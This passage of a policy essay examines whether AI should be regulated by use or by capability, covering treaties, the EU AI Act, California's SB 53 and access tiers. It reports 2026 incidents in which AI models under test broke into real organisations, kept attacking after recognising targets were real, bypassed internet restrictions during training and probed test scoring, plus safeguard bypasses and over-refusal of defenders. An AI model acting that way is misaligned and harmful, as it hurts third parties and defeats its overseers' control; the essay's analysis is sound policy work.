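The later conventions' ban on possession is harder to apply to AI. Mustard gas shells have no peaceful use, so banning them took away nobody's livelihood. General-purpose models have lawful users almost everywhere, and a ban on possessing them would also take them away from people who use them to protect networks. The Geneva Protocol addressed states at war with each other, while an AI treaty would have to deal with criminals and companies in peacetime. The cases of Ethiopia and Iraq are good evidence that a promise about use is weak when nothing else supports it, but they don't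 show that an AI treaty should ban possession as well.

### Agreements that already address AI by its uses

Governments have begun work on several AI agreements, most of which cover how people use AI. None has a system for checking compliance like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Agreement | What it covers | How anyone checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Activities with AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | A conference of member states, once the convention is in force |
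| US-China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No procedure |
| Autonomous weapons talks, ongoing | Weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human involvement | Not settled |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Talks about risks and contact after incidents, with no banned uses | Not applicable |
| US-China understanding, November 2026 | Major military operations | No procedure announced |

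The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention covers activities throughout an AI system's life, from design to retirement, but only where they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States must match their measures to how severe and how likely the harm is. The convention has no list of capabilities and no compute threshold.

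The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI has large exclusions. It doesn't cover national defence, and states don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security exclusion a blanket exemption and adds that, according to the official commentary, it applies whatever type of organisation is involved. The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights.

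The other gap is in how the convention covers private companies, which build nearly all of the strongest models. Each state must apply the convention to public authorities, but for private companies it can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway declared that it would apply the principles in full and Ukraine that it would take other measures, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU declared that it would meet the obligation through the AI Act. A company's duties under the convention will therefore depend heavily on where it operates.

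The database listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but neither China nor Russia. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

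Portfolio reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning it is a binding treaty in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Signing it earns a government some credit without forcing it to change its laws. Under the general law of treaties, though, signatories must avoid defeating the convention's purpose. If it enters into force, the conference of its members will interpret it and monitor how states carry it out, but the conference is not a court and can't impose sanctions.

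In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rule covers only use. It doesn't limit which models either military may build, or stop either from using AI to interpret radar signals or plan strikes. Neither side can inspect the other's launch procedures, but the commitment may still hold fairly well because neither country's leader has much reason to hand that decision to a machine.

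A broader version followed in November 2026, after President Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it on television, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but probably not the second. Bessent mentioned no text that would settle which version applies and no way to check compliance.

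Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. States add protocols to the treaty to cover particular weapons. A 1995 protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but still allows soldiers to use lasers to measure distance. This shows that states can restrict one purpose of a widely used technology. A similar ban would be harder to apply to AI, because a model's weights reveal less about its purpose than a laser weapon's design does.

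A review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for government experts to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Decisions need consensus, so any one country can block them. In October, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee to call for negotiations.

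The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Checking compliance with such rules would be difficult. A drone that waits for a person to approve each strike can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step. Investigators might establish whether a person approved a strike from the drone's records, if its owner kept them and handed them over.

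In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. Neither arrangement prohibits anything. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the two governments had not said which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share.

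Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need laws requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources without authorisation. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Both incidents could happen without anyone choosing a harmful use, so a ban on harmful purposes would not clearly apply.

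Before the Shenzhen meeting, the agenda for Bessent's talks with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, included safety protocols and standards for testing advanced models as well as the channel. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) adds that earlier talks had produced few tangible results. Testing standards concern what models can do, so if the two countries agree on them, their cooperation will extend beyond uses.

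### The best case for a treaty on uses

A use-only treaty would be most convincing if it covered a few purposes that almost every government already condemns. It could ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons without a human decision, to attack hospitals and power grids in peacetime, or to make biological or chemical weapons. Diplomats wouldn't need to agree on how to measure a model's abilities, and people who use the same models for email or network security would be unaffected. The treaty would also continue to apply as technology changes. The Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose test covered Novichok before anyone had listed it. The EU's compute threshold, by contrast, covers a different part of the market each year.

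Rival states might also accept a treaty on uses more readily than inspections of their laboratories. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between Washington and Beijing allow. But major military powers have also resisted limits on use, opposing binding rules on a single class of weapon at the November conference. So far, the great powers have accepted such limits mainly in unenforceable statements.

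Some uses of AI that a treaty might ban are already illegal. The Biological Weapons Convention bans making biological weapons, with or without AI, and breaking into a foreign hospital's network is a crime nearly everywhere. A new treaty would add little by banning these uses again, so it would need to add duties that help states discover and respond to breaches.

One such duty would be to require companies that host models to keep records and report serious misuse, much as Triolo proposes for incidents. States would also have to answer for what people on their territory do. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to pass criminal laws that apply its bans to private persons, and an AI treaty would need the same requirement.

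Investigators need the authority to name whoever was responsible. The OPCW's staff gained a general power to do this only in 2018, after Russia blocked renewal of an earlier joint investigation with the UN in Syria. Governments must then be willing to punish the offender, which they were not in the cases of Ethiopia and Iraq.

The treaty would also need a rule for AI systems that cause harm without anyone intending it, including during a developer's own tests. The purpose test would not cover these cases, because the developer's purpose is lawful. A duty of care on whoever runs the system would fill the gap, but how strict that duty is should depend on how capable the system is.

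Even with all of this in place, the treaty would work only where responding after the event is good enough. It probably is for most fraud and many cyberattacks, because the victims can restore their systems and the attacker may want to strike again. But an engineered virus that spreads between people could reach every signatory country before investigators traced it to a laboratory and a model.

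## Whether harm can come before deployment

Many proposals for regulating AI start at release. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. An opinion piece written afterward in Observer argues that companies should keep developing stronger models and that the checks should come before a model becomes widely available. Its author compares this with medicine, where laboratories routinely work on dangerous compounds and safety testing keeps them out of pharmacies until they are ready.

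Most use-based rules apply only once somebody offers a system for a use or puts it to one, so they depend on a model being unable to hurt anyone before then. But the comparison with medicine leaves out the laboratory, where people who work with a dangerous virus must follow containment rules years before they have a vaccine to sell. AI laboratories may need similar rules, because in 2026 several AI models got into other organisations' computers while developers were still testing the models.

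### When the EU's Act starts to apply

The AI Act begins to apply at different points for systems and for models. Under Article 2, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, the Act applies to a provider that places an AI system on the EU market or puts it into service in the EU. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. A company's own use counts as putting into service, so if a developer gives an AI agent to its staff in Paris, the Act probably covers the agent even if the developer sells nothing. It is much less clear whether the Act also covers the model inside the agent, and the duties about dangerous capabilities apply to the model.

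Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo for the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, calls this an open question and leans towards coverage. His best argument comes from recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs in the Act's preamble. Its full text, on ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, contains three relevant statements:

- If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
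- The duties on models don't apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.
- Systemic-risk models should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".

A frontier laboratory's newest model is usually a systemic-risk model that the staff are still researching, so "always" is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes prototypes. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, resolves part of this conflict by denying the internal-process exception to systemic-risk models. On that reading, the example developer's model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, would come under the Act once the Paris staff used it in an agent for their everyday work, but not while they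 were only testing it.

The Commission's later guidelines also count some internal uses as placing a model on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these are uses that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Using a model to build the next commercial model might well be essential in this sense. But the guidelines are not binding, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. Article 2 mentions only the market, and a court could decide that legislators meant to limit it to that.

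Whether the Act applies also depends on location. A company that uses a system internally, with all its staff in California, has not put it into service in the EU. Pistillo thinks the Act could still apply if the company shared the system's research results with European colleagues who then used them, because Article 2 also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. A developer could avoid this by keeping the results out of the EU.

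### The exclusions for research and for armies

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase most naturally means planned trials outside the laboratory, so a laboratory test in which the system gets out by accident probably doesn't count as one.

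Article 2(6) separately excludes systems and models specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. On Pistillo's narrow reading, using a general-purpose model for research shouldn't exempt it, because the model has many purposes. Recital 25 also keeps other AI systems used in research under the Act.

The Act doesn't define scientific research, but recital 25 distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research. Pistillo compares this to a similar distinction in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH treats work as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and has a separate category for work on developing products. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific research, while improving the training process for a company's next commercial model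 would be product research. He concedes that the line is blurry, since some pure science is done on a huge scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and a general discovery about training can end up in a product.

The military exclusion in Article 2(3) depends on a system's purpose. It covers AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. A system intended for both soldiers and civilians stays under the Act. According to Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, the wording dates from the last stage of the negotiations, and distinguishing national security from public security is likely to be difficult. The distinction matters because police work, unlike national security, is on the high-risk list.

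This exclusion mentions only systems, while the research exclusions mention models as well. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU therefore keeps its duties for the model even if an army is one of its customers. But a state laboratory that trained a model only for its country's armed forces would probably have no duties under the Act at any stage. An accident during its tests could still affect civilians.

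### California's rule on internal use

California's Senate Bill 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It therefore combines a capability-based trigger with a developer-based one. Pistillo quotes its requirement that these developers assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. The example developer would have to do this even if it never sold the model.

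The bill's reporting duty is much narrower. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart's summary, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to state officials. But under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into another company during a test and hurt nobody might or might not meet that description. California's law applies early enough, but developers must report only severe incidents.

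### What happened in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best documented of the year's cases. It took place over the weekend of 11 July, while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents under test had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in an internal tool in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, and that its agents also got into other companies' environments.

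Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI first named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not yet released (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). In a fuller account in August, it said that an "internal-only research model" of about the same scale as Sol was mostly responsible. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. The security firm CrowdStrike helped it check what had happened. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, but METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that they had mainly been trying to work out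 how the test was scored.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had got into the real systems of three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. The earliest of the six was from April. Claude had been instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

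Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials from one company, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and kept attacking after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security firm, whose credentials Claude then used to continue its attack. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's website but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

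Most of these details come only from Anthropic, though it promised METR access to all the transcripts. Anthropic also cautions that three uncontrolled incidents are not enough to show that newer models behave better.

In the third case, on 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past restrictions on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and then paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Nobody reported any damage from the September run, so it is better evidence that models can get past restrictions during training than that they cause harm at that stage.

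### Which rules would have applied

| Case | Stage | EU-style list of uses | Purpose test | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Testing | No entry fits | Not met, since testing is lawful | Applies if the rule starts before release |
| Anthropic's three organisations, from April | Testing | No entry fits | Not met, unless it also limits the means | Applies if the rule starts before release |
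| OpenAI's training run, September | Training | No use to list | Not met | Applies if the rule starts during training |

The duties attached to the EU's list take effect in December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). They would not have helped even if they had already been in force, because none of these models was a product with a declared purpose when it did the damage.

A purpose test fails because testing a model's abilities is a lawful purpose. The chemical convention's condition about types and quantities suggests a stricter rule, which would allow only the means that a permitted purpose requires. Anthropic's test would have breached this rule because it had an internet connection it didn't need. Investigators could have enforced the rule afterwards, but it would not have prevented the break-ins, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was there.

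A model above a capability threshold can still escape regulation if the rule doesn't apply until release. OpenAI's internal model was about as large as Sol, so it was almost certainly far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Yet *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the German policy institute cep, concludes that the incident probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and the reporting duty concerns models on the market. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI's duties for Sol might still apply to Sol's part in the attack.

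Another possibility is the duty to assess risks, which Bloomberg's sources had in mind when they described the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment. Pistillo notes that the Act's Code of Practice extends this duty over a model's whole life, including development before release. That helps with a model the company later sells, but it may not help with one kept internal, like the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

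A capability trigger is not enough by itself. The EU has one and may still have missed the year's most serious incident, because the duties were tied to placing models on the market. A rule that applies to a sufficiently capable model from the start of training, wherever the developer keeps it, would have covered all three cases.

### How much the incidents prove

Defenders of rules on use can point out that the damage was modest. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face contained the attack, and Anthropic's incidents involved simple techniques. Laws on hacking and negligence already apply to AI companies, and Hugging Face went to the police.

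Those laws are hard to apply to cases like these, though. Hacking offences usually require intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Victims can sue for negligence only if they know what happened. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing before it told them, and Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. If neither company had published its findings, Anthropic's victims would probably still not know whom to sue.

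The tests were also riskier than ordinary use in one respect, because developers switch off safeguards during an evaluation to measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in all three incidents. A rule that starts at release therefore doesn't cover the period when developers deliberately turn these safeguards off.

These cases establish that a developer can harm strangers before it has any customers, but they can't settle whether a future accident of this kind could be catastrophic.

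### AI research as an internal use

OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. People worry most about models being used internally for AI research. Pistillo summarises the concern as a feedback loop in which models help to build better models, progress accelerates, and people lose the ability to understand or check the results. The EU's Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

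Two companies published measurements in September 2026. Anthropic, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings, so a change in how those models rate the work could shift the figure. Nobody outside the company has reproduced the estimate.

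OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it had set the year before with a target date of September 2026. By its definition, the intern works under human direction to complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities". This claim of success also rests on the company's own measurement. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

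Both companies have commercial reasons to report fast progress, and neither figure shows that research as a whole has sped up by the same proportion. Still, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months would be large even if the ratings were off by half. The companies can do all of this work without customers, and most of it takes place in the United States. Whether the EU's Act covers it depends on the arguments above about recital 97 and location. Covering the system alone would achieve little, because AI research is not on the high-risk list and the Act imposes few duties for unlisted systems.

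### Adding internal uses to the list

Supporters of use-based rules can reasonably reply that the law could list these activities as uses. Legislators could add an area to Annex III for "testing a model's ability to attack computer systems" and another for "using a model to develop other AI models". Howard wanted SB 1047 to treat internal deployment like any other deployment, so the idea fits the use-based position well.

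The repair would work better here than for criminal misuse. Criminals won't register their purpose, but an AI developer has an address, internal records and staff whom a regulator can question. A listed entry for hacking tests could require the developer to check that the test environment is sealed, monitor the tests as they run and report any escape. Those duties address the mistakes that led to the July break-in and Anthropic's incidents. The EU would also have to narrow the exclusion for testing in Article 2(8).

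AI research is harder to list because so many people do it. A university group might train a modest general-purpose model and use it to label data for the next one. A student might ask a chatbot to fix a training script. Neither has much to do with a runaway feedback loop, so the drafters would have to limit the entry to the strongest models or the largest developers. The entry would then name a use, but a capability-based or developer-based trigger would determine whom it covers.

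A list can also only include a use or leave it out, while the concern here is how much of a developer's research AI does. Nearly every AI company already uses AI to write some of its code. If the law applied only once models did a quarter or half of the research, somebody would have to measure that share, and the best-known measurement so far relies on the developer's own models as judges. A simpler rule would require the largest developers to report how they use models in research, whatever the share. Signatories to the Code of Practice must already do something similar, by describing how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

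The repair leaves out training. During training, a model has no purpose that a provider could declare, because it isn't yet doing a job for anyone. OpenAI's agent was being trained, not carrying out a listed use, when it reached the outside chatbot in September. Legislators could add "training a model that can use tools" to the list, but that would cover thousands of small projects unless they also set a threshold for compute or capability.

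Rules that apply only to listed uses do not cover the theft of a model's weights. If a foreign intelligence service copies a finished model while it is in storage, the developer has not yet used it for anything. The thief's later uses may be illegal, but the thief is unlikely to obey the law or appear in court. Protection has to come from the developer's security, and how much security is reasonable depends on what the model can do, since a program that predicts loan repayments does not need protection from foreign spies.

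According to the European Commission, the EU's duties for systemic-risk models include protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against theft. If the developer intends to sell the model, the Code of Practice's safety commitments also apply during development. If the developer intends to keep the model to itself, whether it must protect the model depends on the same disputed reading of recital 97.

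## Whether uses can be seen and controlled

A rule on uses works only if someone can see those uses. A company that runs a model on its own servers knows who its customers are and what they type. If someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, no company sees what the new holders do with them. A government that runs its own models can watch its staff use them, but it has good reasons to keep what it sees secret.

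### When the developer runs the model

Customers of a hosted model send their requests to the developer's servers, or to a cloud company that runs the model for the developer. The host can ask customers to prove who they are, log their requests, refuse some requests and close accounts. Access tiers combine these controls into levels of permission that determine which verified users may use which functions.

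In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both set up tiers of access based on their models' hacking ability. Anthropic began on 7 April with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix their code before attackers had similar tools.

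On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join the project. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for such a model to be released to everyone.

A week later it released one. Claude Fable 5, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, for vetted organisations, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When a classifier flags a request about hacking or certain kinds of biology, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fortune (2026) reported that in early data at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable. Outside testers, including the British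 and American governments, tested the safeguards by attacking them before the launch. Still, the company changed its public view of whether adequate safeguards existed within seven days, and customers had to trust that the change was justified.

OpenAI controls hacking requests both with filters around a model and by training the model to refuse. In August it divided Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, into two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with further training for security work. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced hacking requests with its filters on and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference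 to these requests because OpenAI had also trained Sol to refuse them.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. The public version reviews and patches code, but Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that it refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, short programs that show how a flaw lets an attacker in. At first, only a small group of testers could use the full cyber functions.

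| Model, 2026 | The company's judgement of what it could do | The limits on use that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Beats all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws | About 50 selected organisations, for defence |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | One model with Mythos-level hacking ability | Filters for the public, fewer safeguards for vetted partners |
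| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August | High cyber ability, below OpenAI's top level | Approved defenders in Daybreak Red |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's top level, Critical | Restricted public version, full cyber functions for a few testers |

In every row, the company judged the model's abilities before deciding who could use it for what. Nobody checks a person's identity before letting them use an ordinary model to correct their spelling. So these tiers control uses, but a judgement of capability triggers them.

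Toh and Jain (2026) make this order an explicit rule in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*: "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands". They would rate each system on its capability, autonomy, field, and declared use and safety record, and put it in the highest tier that any of these indicates. A system offered to schools would still go into the most restricted tier if it could hack as well as Mythos. They also want regulators, not developers, to assign the tiers.

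### One scan, two purposes

A network scan sends short messages to every address in a range and records which machines answer and what software they run. Network owners and intruders order the same scan to find forgotten servers that nobody has updated.

A host could ask for proof of ownership. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already do this by asking the applicant to put a particular code on the site. This check would work for a retailer scanning its own website, but not for a consultant hired to test somebody else's network, and an intruder who already controlled a server could pass it. Ownership is the wrong thing to check for open-source software, because anyone may read the source code and report its flaws.

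Without such proof, a classifier has to decide from the text. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) divides requests into benign, harmful and ambiguous ones. Asking the model to find vulnerabilities is ambiguous, and Fable's classifiers block it. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign, so that someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

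Most of the users a classifier blocks will be honest, because honest users far outnumber intruders. Suppose a host receives a million requests for scans, 100 of them from intruders, and that some clue in the wording lets a classifier catch 99% of the intruders while wrongly flagging 1% of the owners. It would stop 99 intruders and 9,999 owners. If the two groups use identical words, the classifier can't tell them apart, and the host must refuse everybody or nobody.

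Defenders have met this problem in practice. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's checks might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security. When OpenAI tested Astra with prompts meant to get round its restrictions, the model refused 91.5% of them, against 59% for Sol. About one in twelve still got past Astra's own training, though OpenAI adds separate filters and monitoring.

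Looking at a whole account helps, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued. Someone who asks for a scan, then for an exploit, then for a way to copy a customer database looks different from an administrator who asks for a scan every Monday. But the host can see the difference only if it keeps records. Anthropic requires customers of its Mythos models to let it store their data for 30 days by default, which is awkward for a hospital or a law firm. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company is preparing a system that monitors records kept in the customer's own infrastructure. If an attacker divides the work among several accounts, the host also has to connect them.

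Vetting avoids much of this by checking the requester once instead of judging every request. OpenAI verifies the identity of Daybreak users, requires them to make legal statements about their work, and monitors what they do. Since September it has also required individual members to use hardware security keys, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. A host can also lift one restriction and keep another. VKTR reports that Anthropic planned to give some biomedical researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place.

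Vetting is hard to scale. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos in June, while Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the best cyber tools. On those figures, at most one in a thousand had access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes the related complaint that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools, and a defender without access has a commercial problem as well as a security one.

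Anthropic has since widened its Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals fewer restrictions, and in October it split the program into three tiers. Checks at that scale have to be quick. One security researcher applied to an earlier version at noon and was approved at 3:27 that afternoon (AppSec Santa, 2026). The speed helps a defender in the middle of an attack but leaves less time to catch a false applicant. This is one person's experience, and the application named a public research practice that would have been easy to check.

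### Export controls on users, June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government tried to control both models by restricting who could use them. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used export controls on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

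Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Even a passport check at sign-up would have missed some users, because many people reach a model through a sales platform or coding tool whose maker holds the account. The host can identify the toolmaker but not the person typing. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every internal tool that might send requests to the two models and find out which foreign employees could reach the models through those tools.

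Nationality is also a poor guide to what someone intends to do. As written, the order barred a Canadian engineer on Anthropic's safety staff but not an American ransomware gang.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic first said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Because a flaw must be found before it can be fixed, a thief who had stolen the code could make the same request as a maintainer and ignore the repair.

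Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This evidence suggests that the government had restricted Fable over an ability that other models already had. But most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. The company says the order gave no specifics, and the government may have had concerns it did not share.

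Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 stayed restricted. This makes sense as control by user, because Mythos went to a short list of known American organisations, while Fable would go to anyone with an account.

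The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and users got Fable back the next day. By then, Anthropic had added a control on the model, a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags more innocent requests during routine coding. Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

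OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to partners that officials had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety testing but said on X that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers" (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

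The episode suggests that access can be controlled by user when the users are few and the host already knows them. For a public product, this control failed within hours, and the order became a ban on the model. Mint suspects that officials knew this would happen and used the only power they had. If so, the order was not a real test of whether a company could separate users by nationality, but it still showed that Anthropic could not.

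### When anyone can download the weights

Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, was one of the models that reproduced Fable's demonstration. The American government could not have switched it off. Anyone who has the model file can run it without an account, a log or a classifier.

The developer can't update the safeguards on a downloaded copy either. Only those trained into the weights remain, and they are cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. That model is now old, but the method needs only the weights and some example conversations.

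Some control over the use of open models remains possible because the largest ones need expensive hardware. A trillion-weight model fits on a portable drive, but running it takes far more memory than an ordinary home computer has, so many users will rent servers. The rental company knows who is paying, but it usually can't see what they ask the model, and renters could object strongly if it tried. Smaller models run on a desktop computer, so their users don't need a rental company.

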